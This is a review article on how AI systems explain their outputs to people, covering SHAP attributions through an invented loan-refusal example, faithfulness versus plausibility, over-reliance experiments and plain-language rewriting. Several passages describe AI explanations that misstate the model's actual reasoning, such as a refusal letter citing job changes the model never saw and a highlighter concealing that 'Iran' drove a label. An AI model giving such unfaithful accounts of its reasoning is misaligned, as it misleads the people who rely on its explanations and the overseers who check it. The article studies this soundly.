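# How AI systems explain themselves to people: wording, level of detail, charts and highlights

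## What an AI explanation is and how a reader takes it

An AI explanation is what a system shows or says to tell a person why it gave an output or why they should believe it. Researchers first studied these explanations seriously in the 1980s, for expert systems (programs that reasoned from hand-written rules). *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes a revival of interest in the 2010s, largely because users did not trust the newer systems enough to adopt them.

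Most AI explanations that people now see are one of three kinds. The first is text written by a language model, such as the paragraph of reasons it produces when a user asks why it recommended refusing a loan. The second is a feature attribution, which gives each input (a word, a pixel, an income figure) a number for how much it changed the output. Software usually draws these numbers as a bar chart. The third is a highlight or heatmap, which marks the input itself. A highlight uses colour, bold or underlining to make some words of a text stand out, and a heatmap lays colour over the parts of an image that an attribution method scores highly.

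A heatmap is often a feature attribution shown in colour. A written explanation is different because a language model generates its reasons the way it generates any other text, and that process doesn't ensure that they match the computation that produced the answer.

### The loan example and SHAP values

In this invented example, a lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The model's estimates average 30% across all applicants. Its estimate for one applicant is 62%, and the lender refuses her. A feature attribution divides the 32-point difference among the model's inputs: her high debt adds 22 percentage points, her short credit history adds 14, and her income subtracts 4.

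$$30 + 22 + 14 - 4 = 62$$

These contributions are SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a way to give each feature an importance for one particular prediction. The arithmetic comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. A baseline plus the contributions has to equal the model's output:

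$$\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(x)$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the baseline (30), $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, and $f(x)$ is the output (62).

SHAP gets the 22 for debt by averaging over every order in which someone guessing the model's output could learn the facts about the applicant. Before any facts are known, the best guess is the average, 30. If the debt comes first, it raises the guess by 18 points to 48, and the credit history then raises it to 66. If the history comes first, it raises the guess only to 40, and the debt then adds 26 points to reach 66. Debt adds more in the second case because, in this model, heavy debt counts for more when the history is short. Averaging gives 22 for debt and 14 for history (the average of 10 and 18). Income lowers the guess by 4 wherever it comes in the order.

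The 22 is less definite than it looks, because someone has to decide what the guess should be while the debt is still unknown. Averaging the model's output over the debts of all applicants can give different bars from averaging only over the debts of people with similar incomes, even for the same applicant and model. Lundberg and Lee initially used the expected output given the features already observed, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Once the rule for unknown features is fixed, a theorem shows that SHAP values are the only solution with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of rule open and that this choice matters.

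### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model computed, and plausible when it sounds right to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers in natural language processing kept confusing the two, although an explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the lender adds a language model to write its refusal letters, and it writes that the applicant has changed jobs too often. A loan officer would find that reason believable, but the risk model has no employment data, so the letter is plausible and unfaithful. Suppose another lender's chart gives 9 points to the hour of the night when the applicant sent the form. If the model did use the hour, the chart is faithful, even though most readers would assume it had a bug. It is also more useful to that lender than a sensible-looking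 chart, because it exposes a fault in the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that case. They also imagined a heatmap that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because the silly-looking explanations would put them off the wrong answers, even though every heatmap misstates what the model relied on. So better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. A reader's approval does not prove it either, because someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

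*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached its answer even when the answer is wrong, and that a person checking the answer needs this kind of explanation.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something. The 22 points for debt, for example, are an average that leaves out the separate values of 18 and 26. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given task or input.

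Results from 2026 on language models that explain their own answers are mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), such explanations improved predictions of what the model would do by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The predictors were also models, so this is evidence about what the explanations contain, not yet about what people learn from them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input in a way that should change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady trend past a modest level of capability. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state,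 such as "I'm uncertain", shifted with the framing while the state itself stayed fixed.

These tests measure different things, so their results may not really conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because every test must rely on a proxy. A written account probably carries information about the model, but a reader can't tell from the text which parts carry it.

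### From the computation to the reader's belief

Even a faithful explanation goes through three steps before it becomes a reader's belief. A person or program selects what to report from the computation and puts it into words or a picture, and then the reader interprets it.

The loan chart is already incomplete at the selection stage, because its bars of 22 and 14 don't show that debt and a short history make each other worse.

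Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, discusses a calculator that gives a man called John a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. The accurate explanation is a list of inputs: white male, 67 years old, a pack a day for 50 years, no family history, high school graduate. The alternative is a single sentence saying that John has smoked heavily for 50 years and so may get lung cancer despite his family history. Reiter concedes that this sentence describes the model less accurately, since the model does not sort facts into good and bad, but guesses that people will understand it better. The sentence also omits the 6%, and "may" could equally describe a 60% risk. Layout can obscure information too. In a heatmap drawn in pale yellow on white, for example, the important region is present but hard to pick out.

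Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide a reader's understanding of an explanation into perceiving the marks on the screen, comprehending how they fit together, and interpreting them as information about the model. The applicant may see the 22-point bar, know that a longer bar means a bigger contribution, and still conclude that paying off her debt would bring the risk down to 40%. The bar does not support that conclusion, because it compares her with the average applicant, not with herself without the debt. When Labarta and colleagues asked 455 people questions about heatmaps, average accuracy was 51% and average confidence was 73%.

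### Explanation as conversation

Much of what a reader adds at the interpreting stage follows rules, and the rules come from ordinary talk. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative effort in which people expect four things of each other, which he called maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
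- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

People rely on these maxims even when a speaker seems to break one. In Miller's example, someone asks a friend about the food at an event, and the friend replies that it was certainly healthy. The listener concludes that it did not taste good. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature.

In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton applied this to explanation. He distinguished diagnosing the causes of an event from explaining them to someone, which is a conversation and therefore subject to the maxims. Miller brought Hilton's model into AI in a review drawing on more than 250 social science publications, and argued that the maxims apply to pictures as well as words. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) likewise counts layout as a source of such inferences.

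Miller's best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the alternative unsaid. SHAP values compare an applicant with the average applicant. But suppose the woman with the 62% wants to know why the bank refused her and accepted her brother, who has the same income and debt but has had a credit card for twenty years. The answer is the credit history, but the chart has debt at the top. The chart is accurate, but it doesn't answer her question because it compares her with the average applicant instead of her brother.

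Explanations are also selected. An event may have an endless list of causes, and people expect to hear one or two of them, with a bias towards the abnormal ones. They are social, too, in that an explainer fits the explanation to what the listener already knows. Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police file on George, whom the police had charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They picked causes that they thought the other person had not heard about, and gave a different explanation of the same fight when the partner's knowledge was different. (There is a further finding, that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. A bare "62%" would leave most applicants asking why.)

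One can take the social view further and treat explaining as something both parties do together. A person explaining something watches for signs of confusion and helps where the listener gets stuck. What needs explaining often changes along the way. For example, an applicant may first ask why the bank refused her, then ask what she should do about it. A bar chart allows none of this. A chat with a language model at least lets the user ask a follow-up question, though the model usually receives only what the user types.

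### What readers infer from emphasis and omission

If readers assume that an explainer includes only relevant facts, they will treat any fact it includes as relevant. Miller describes an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of David, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about David made less extreme predictions, higher for the 3-hour David and lower for the 31-hour one. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told one group that the facts were drawn at random from David's history, so people had no reason to think someone had chosen them for their relevance, and the effect disappeared.

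Omission works the same way. Highlight some words in a text, and a reader will tend to take the rest for unimportant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list the claims that a reader could reasonably attach to a highlight, among them that the marked words include everything that informed the decision. (The list comes from their own reasoning and not from a survey of readers.)

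They show how badly this can go with a made-up film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The imaginary system has two parts. A selector picks the words to highlight, and a predictor, which receives only those words, labels the review positive or negative. Here the selector highlights "disappointed", and the predictor wrongly labels the review negative. By the usual standard the highlight is faithful, because the predictor received only that word. But the selector treats "Iran" as a strong sign of a negative review, and that determined the label. It highlighted "disappointed" instead because its training rewarded highlights like the ones people make, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the label to positive. A reader who sees only the highlight would think the system had simply misjudged "disappointed",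 and would have no reason to suspect "Iran".

People's habit of filling in gaps can also help them. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested 114 people on a monitoring task under time pressure, with an AI assistant that sent alerts. A baseline assistant named every problem in full, in the order they began. The other assistant used a model of what the listener knew to leave out whatever the listener could fill in. People resolved the shortened alerts sooner and almost as reliably as the full ones, and they detected more problems overall. However, the experimenters controlled what participants knew beforehand, so the assistant had a sound basis for deciding what to leave out.

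A lender's standard letter has no such basis. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) traces one class of misunderstandings to this situation, where speaker and listener start from different background assumptions and the listener, following the ordinary maxims, infers something the speaker never meant. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes to score an explanation by how much better the listener can expect to do by acting on it than by acting on what they believed before. The score can fall below zero even if the explanation contains no false statement. For example, if the letter gives high debt as the reason for the refusal, the applicant may infer that her credit history was fine, spend her savings on clearing the debt, and apply again with the same short history and no savings.

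## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

The applicant who spends her savings on clearing her debt might well say in a survey that she understood the refusal letter, but her answer would measure her feeling of understanding. Researchers have other ways to test what a reader has understood, and the same reader can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Five measures

Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, went through 34 publications on testing explanations with people, and sorted the tests by what a participant receives and what the participant has to supply in return. Five measures cover most of the ground:

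- Comprehension questions ask about the content of the explanation, such as which factor raised this applicant's estimate the most. The score is the share of correct answers.
- Prediction tasks present a new case and ask what the model will output. One variant changes a fact in an old case and asks what happens to the output.
- Error-finding tasks ask the reader to notice that the model is wrong, or that it is right for a bad reason. Researchers call the second of these "Clever Hans" detection, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.
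- Reliance tasks give the reader a real decision to make with the AI's answer in view, and count how often the reader goes along with it.
- Self-ratings ask people how well they think they understand, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of trust, confidence and satisfaction belong here too.

Reliance needs two numbers. Let $r_{\text{right}}$ be the share of the AI's correct answers that a person accepts, and $r_{\text{wrong}}$ the share of its incorrect answers that the person accepts, which is over-reliance. If a question has only two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the person's own accuracy is

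$$p \, r_{\text{right}} + (1-p)(1 - r_{\text{wrong}})$$

Ideally, people would accept the AI's answer at a rate of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability $p$, an explanation that raises both rates by the same amount $d$ changes people's accuracy by $(2p-1)d$. So when the AI is right more than half the time, any text that makes people more likely to agree with it will improve their accuracy, even if the text contains no information about the case.

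Suppose a loan officer reads the applicant's chart, and a researcher tests her comprehension by asking which factor mattered most. She correctly answers debt. She then has to predict the model's estimate for the applicant's brother, who has the same debt and income but a twenty-year credit history. She subtracts the 14 points for short history from the applicant's 62% and predicts 48%. The model's estimate is 35%, which she could not have worked out from the chart because it doesn't show how debt and history affect each other.

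Being able to predict a model's outputs is also different from being able to find its errors. At the lender whose model used the hour of the night, an officer could learn from the charts that late applications score worse, predict every estimate correctly, and never report the use of the hour as a fault. And if an officer overrules a bad refusal because she knows the family, she earns a good reliance score even if she didn't understand the chart.

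### The illusion of explanatory depth

People think they understand how things work in more depth than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and psychologists found this flaw in self-ratings well before anyone looked for it in AI explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain how the items worked.

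Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, and found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. This comparison matters because a hard exam might lower anyone's confidence.

This has several possible explanations. One is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing what goes on inside it. A SHAP chart seems likely to cause the first confusion because it names the parts and puts a number beside each one.

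In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this by having participants play private lenders on an invented lending platform. Each participant saw 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest (a model that takes a vote among many decision trees). The requests appeared in a table that shaded each fact about the borrower according to its SHAP value. Forty people did the task with a moderator while thinking aloud, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. Participants rated their own understanding at five points, and between ratings they explained the model's behaviour in their own words and predicted its outputs.

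Chromik reports that average ratings fell over the session in both groups. Participants who relied on quick impressions spent less time and scored lower on the tests than those who worked analytically, yet they rated their understanding higher and were more confident in their predictions. A lender that chose its explanations by user ratings would therefore have given more weight to the people who understood less.

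*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow, because people may mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. This prediction rests on argument rather than experiment, but it fits what researchers found when they began testing language models.

### When the test is not the task

Testing people's understanding instead of asking them to rate it can still mislead researchers, because they may choose the wrong test. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, studied artificial exercises that researchers use in place of real decisions, such as predicting the AI's answer from its explanation. Neither results on these exercises nor ratings of trust and preference predicted how well people did when they made the actual decision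 with the AI's help. This is probably because someone who has to predict the AI's output must study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can glance at the explanation and accept the AI's answer.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, measured people's decisions. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI on its own was more accurate than the people using it. That is weak evidence because of the $(2p-1)d$ term. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Its advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

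Those were specialised models. Language models write fluent prose, and in 2023 Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what that does to fact-checking. Crowd workers judged whether difficult claims were true. They got 59% right with no help, 74% with a short explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), and 73% with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, which took them two and a half times as long to work through. That makes the explanation look like a bargain. But ChatGPT's verdict was correct on only 78% of the claims, and the average conceals what happened on the rest:

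| | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People did worse than chance on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. The exact figures deserve little weight because each condition had only 16 people and the model is long out of date.

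Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. People then accepted its wrong answers less often, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. A model asked to argue both sides has to argue for the false one too. For example, one true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that Neptune has 14, which is consistent with the claim.

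### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of a language model's response. By "explanation" they mean the details that support an answer, whether or not those details reflect how the model reached it. In a preliminary study, however, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine took its responses to describe, at least roughly, how it had arrived at its answers.

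ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks. Participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, slightly above their confidence when they agreed with correct answers. They then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain step by step. Their answers changed in three of 47 cases, and their confidence went up in 19. (The sample is tiny, and Kim and colleagues used it only to find out what to test next.)

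The researchers next tested three things that had swayed people: explanations, clickable sources, and contradictions within an explanation. In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants were not told this. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three sources, or with both. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

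| Theta's answer came with | Agreed, answer right | Agreed, answer wrong | Justification rating, answer right | Justification rating, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

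Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. The first result is firmer because the main statistical model tests it directly. When people had only an explanation to go on, they rated the justification 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so how good the justification seemed did not help them tell whether to believe the answer. Adding an explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a correct answer from 71% to 28%.

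Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people opened sources. All the sources were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues suspect that fake or broken links would not help, and could do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

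Whether a designer should show only the sources, without an explanation, depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%, but it also helped with right answers. With the table's figures in the accuracy formula, sources alone do better until the AI is right about 57% of the time, and the combination does better beyond that. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 74% for the combination and 69% for sources alone. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant as they treated Theta, which Kim and colleagues did not test. Even when the combination does better on average, it can still make people more likely to agree with the AI when it is wrong.

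People agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed most of the time. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained accidental contradictions. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because only three questions were involved, something else about them may account for part of the difference.

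### What an explanation is for

Researchers disagree about what to do with results like these, and the disagreement starts with the purpose of an explanation.

One position is that only understanding should count. Chromik cites the philosopher Andrés Páez, who would judge an explanation by the practical understanding it gives its user. This position excludes persuasion because the explainer often has something to gain. A lender, for example, chooses how to explain its own refusals and would rather applicants didn't dispute them. Chromik and co-authors collected "dark patterns" of explanation, designs that serve the provider against the user's interests. One of them, which works if a lender wants fewer complaints, explains a recommendation in several pages of technical language above a convenient button marked "OK".

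Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, argue that explanations persuade whether or not anyone intends them to, so designers should persuade deliberately. Because an AI system is only one possible solution to a person's problem, they argue, an explanation should also cover why the system deserves to be used. They take three kinds of appeal from Aristotle: to reason, to the speaker's credibility, and to the audience's emotions. An appeal to reason alone may fail, as when a person in severe financial trouble offers a genuine diamond ring and everyone takes it for a fake. Similarly, a loan officer might ignore a good chart because she doesn't know who built the model or whether anyone tested it on applicants like hers.

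A case for the system's merit is the same whether today's answer is right or wrong, so it raises reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiments suggest that explanations already do this. Liu and colleagues can reply that their idea of credibility includes whether the system suits the decision at hand. A statement that the model has a poor record with applicants who recently moved to the country is about merit, and it should make the officer more careful with those applicants. Both sides could therefore accept a case for the system that leaves $r_{\text{wrong}}$ no higher than before, and an experiment can check that.

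Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject the project that both sides share. They list the belief that explanations can calibrate trust, meaning match it to how reliable the system is, among five false assumptions of the field. They are criticizing explanations generated after the fact for users of a complex model. They grant that these sometimes increase trust, but argue that the trust does not track whether the model is correct. In one experiment they cite, people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and when the AI was wrong, they did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In another study they cite, the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians dropped by 9.1 percentage points with a biased AI that explained itself. That figure combines the harm from the bias with any effect of the explanation, so it shows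 at most that the explanation failed to protect the clinicians from the bias. Instead of explanations, the researchers propose having domain experts test and certify systems, as regulators do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and designing interfaces that make users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong.

The critique goes too far as a general claim. Sources improved calibration among Theta's users, making them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. A source is part of an explanation by the ordinary meaning of the word, because the system shows it to a person as a reason to believe the output. Kim and colleagues treat sources as separate from explanations, however, and Afroogh and colleagues could reply that sources work by letting people verify the answer, which is what they recommend. A narrower version of the critique is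 well supported, namely that fluent reasons do not help people tell right answers from wrong ones when there is nothing to check the reasons against. Certification alone does not solve this problem. Expert testing may establish that a model is right about nine applicants in ten, but the loan officer still has to work out whether it is wrong about the applicant in front of her, and being made to stop and think only helps if she has something to check.

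## Technical terms and plain language

A loan officer can check an explanation against an applicant's file only if she knows what its words refer to. Three different problems can keep her from knowing this, and people tend to call all of them "jargon."

The simplest problem is a term that the reader doesn't know. Lenders call a credit record with few entries, or only recent ones, a "thin file". An applicant who reads that her file is thin may well think she forgot to enclose a document. Because the term has a settled meaning, a definition or a quick search will correct the misunderstanding.

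It is harder to help a reader who knows the words but doesn't think about the subject in terms of the features they name. Reiter once helped colleagues evaluate explanations from a system that classified leaves. A professor of ecology struggled with some of them because he normally classified leaves by other features. This is an anecdote about one expert, with no scores, but it is hard to see how a glossary would have helped him. A loan officer would have similar trouble with a model that judged applicants by how much their card balances vary from month to month. She could understand every word of an explanation without knowing whether the score was reasonable.

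Reiter would like explanations to give priority to features that the user already knows. That is good advice if the model uses some of them. If it doesn't, an explanation in the ecologist's own terms would be easier for him to follow and also unfaithful. The designer then has to rebuild the model on features that ecologists use, or teach ecologists the ones it has. (Reiter thinks all this matters less when the reader is the engineer debugging the model, who knows its features already.)

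Models also coin terms, inventing or repurposing a word or abbreviation without defining it. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a guide on a site that offers add-ons for AI coding tools, quotes a programmer whose application had something called "initialVerification". Claude, Anthropic's language model, began writing "IV" for it everywhere, and the programmer wondered whether that meant intravenous or the Roman numeral four. Searching for a coined term makes the confusion worse, because the results confidently explain other meanings.

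### Readability scores

The Flesch Reading Ease score, a common measure of plain writing, depends only on the length of the sentences and the words:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text, and 60 to 70 conventionally counts as plain English. "Her credit history is short" has five words and eight syllables, and scores 66. "Her file is thin" has four words and four syllables, and scores 118, above the scale's usual maximum of 100. The formula therefore gives the better score to the sentence that the applicant is more likely to misread. It would also rate "IV" as easier than "initial verification". The score is useful for catching long sentences, but not for catching terms that the reader doesn't know.

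### One refusal, three readers

Software has written different texts from the same data for years. Reiter mentions the Babytalk systems, which summarised data from neonatal intensive care differently for doctors, nurses and parents. Here is the refused loan application from the earlier sections, explained to three readers.

For the data scientist who maintains the model:

> The predicted probability of default is 0.62, compared with a baseline of 0.30. The SHAP values are +0.22 for debt, +0.14 for credit-history length and −0.04 for income. Debt and credit-history length interact, so debt adds 0.18 or 0.26 depending on which of the two is added first.

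For the loan officer:

> The model estimates that she has a 62% chance of default, compared with 30% for the average applicant. The main reason is her high debt, which counts for more because she has little credit history.

For the applicant:

> We refused your application because our model estimated that you were more likely than most applicants to fail to repay. The main reasons were how much you owe and how recently you started borrowing. We can't promise that paying off your debt would be enough, because it would not change how recently you started borrowing.

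The data scientist can add up the numbers and see that debt and history interact, which the bar chart didn't show. But the numbers don't help her judge whether the model is wrong about this particular woman.

The term "thin file" helps the officer because it is shorter than any paraphrase and more exact for someone who uses it every day. It also suggests something to check, such as whether the applicant borrowed for years in another country, where the model has no records. But the officer no longer sees how much each factor contributed, or that income counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

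The applicant's version leaves out all the numbers. It includes a warning against the inference she is most likely to draw, which neither of the other versions has. But without the numbers, she loses the chance to catch a mistake. If the lender has recorded someone else's debt under her name, "how much you owe" won't reveal it, but the amount would. Her version is less precise mostly because it leaves out facts, such as sums of money, that plain language could have included.

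### Plain wording and tested comprehension

Few experiments vary the wording of an explanation while keeping its content the same. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) came close. It covered the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where a program can run without other software reading or changing its data. Although this is a security technology rather than an AI model's decision, it poses the same problem of explaining something unfamiliar, with an intimidating name, to people who may have to decide whether to rely on it.

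The researchers collected 36 existing explanations and built 12 of their own from interchangeable sentences. One sentence had a technical version, with words such as "confidentiality" and "integrity", and a non-technical version. Half the explanations also included a sentence about a specific threat, stating that the environment protects the program even when other software on the computer is malicious. In the first survey, 469 American crowd workers each read one explanation alongside two scenarios, a medical study and a smart-home device, and answered ten true-or-false questions.

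McCall and colleagues advise writers to avoid technical jargon, but their own data give this advice limited support. They compared technical and non-technical wording on ten questions in each of four scenarios (two settings, each with and without AI). Only one of the 40 comparisons was statistically significant, on a question about who is allowed to access the data. There, the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for every wrong one) were 8.5 times as high with the non-technical wording, but the confidence interval ran from about 2 to 57. The non-technical wording also did better on that question in the other three scenarios, but not significantly.

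Naming the threat had a more consistent effect. In three of the four scenarios, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer about malicious software by 2.7 to 3.7. The extra sentence contained the answer, and participants generally did well on what the text told them and much worse on what they had to work out. While 87% knew that the research or development team could access their data, only 57% realised that the same people could steal it. Across all conditions, participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about the technology's protections and 71.5% of those about its limits.

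This suggests that writers should worry somewhat less about vocabulary and more about stating the consequence they want the reader to know. The letter to the applicant, for example, says that paying off the debt may not be enough.

A second survey of 497 people added a list of frequently asked questions with more technical detail. People who had the list did better on some questions about protections and worse on some about limits. In one medical scenario, showing people the list cut their odds of recognising that insiders could misuse the data by about two-thirds. Thirteen people asked for a less technical explanation, and most of them had been required to stay on the list's page for a minute.

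The case for plain wording looks stronger in research on summaries of science, where language models now do much of the rewriting. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared the abstracts of 34,584 papers in the journal *PNAS* with their "significance statements", which the journal asks authors to make understandable to people outside their field. The statements were only slightly easier to read than the abstracts, averaging 13.0 on the Flesch scale against 12.5. Common words made up 70% of the statements and 68% of the abstracts. GPT-4, given 800 of the abstracts and similar instructions, raised the share of common words to 76%.

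Markowitz then had people read either GPT-4's statement or the authors' own, answer a multiple-choice question about the research and summarise it in their own words. People who read GPT-4's version understood the science better and wrote more detailed and concrete summaries. Testing understanding directly gives more valuable evidence than asking for a rating. But GPT-4 may have chosen different facts as well as shorter words, so the result doesn't show how much the vocabulary contributed.

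### What plain language costs

Some experts object that plain language throws information away, and in practice it often does. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much is lost. Its three studies used ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit, each presented at three levels: sentences from the paper itself, a version for educated adults and a very plain version. A science writer did the rewriting for the first study, GPT-3 for the second and GPT-3.5 for the third. About 200 people took part in each study, and each read one summary at every level.

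The science writer's plainest summaries kept 48% of the facts in the original sentences, and GPT-3's kept 42%. For the third study, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain details instead of removing them. Its summaries kept 98% of the facts but grew to about 1,000 words, twice the length of the originals.

People who had never heard of the topic rated the science writer's plainest version 1.5 points easier to read than the original, on a five-point scale. For the long version from GPT-3.5, the gain was under 0.4 points, but different people took part, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. August and colleagues did not check these ratings of ease and confidence with a test. The previous section gave reasons to distrust such ratings, and a summary that leaves out half the facts may well feel easy to understand.

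Rewriting can also introduce errors. One of the researchers found incorrect information in 14 of the 120 passages that GPT-3 generated for the second study, and replaced those passages before any participant saw them. The researcher found none in GPT-3.5's text. Both models are obsolete, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but plain versions still need checking because the readers who need them are usually the least able to notice errors.

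The studies also give little support to the objection that plain language talks down to people who know the subject. In all three, readers who knew the topic well rated the plain summaries about as highly as the original text. However, August and colleagues report that these readers skipped more of the plain summaries, which is a subtler drawback. The most familiar group left about 0.7 more of the five sections unopened in the first study and 0.9 more in the second. Overall, readers most often skipped the section on the research's limitations.

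The evidence for this is thin, though it would be worrying if it held up. The group most familiar with the topic accounted for only 26 of 597 readings in the first study and 54 of 573 in the second. To be in that group in the second study, participants had to claim they had written research papers on the topic. Nobody claimed this in the first study, which used the same ten papers, and participants claimed it five times in the third. The second study was also the only one open to crowd workers without the platform's "master" status, so some of those 54 readings probably came from people clicking through without reading carefully. In the third study, moderately familiar readers skipped the middle version most and the plainest no more than the original, which would be surprising if plain language made them feel patronised.

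The most important objection to plain language in AI explanations is that clear writing persuades. In another of Markowitz's experiments, with 274 people, readers of GPT-4's simpler statements found the scientists more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent, than did readers of the scientists' own statements about the same research. If simple words make a source more credible whether or not it is right, a plain explanation could increase agreement with an AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

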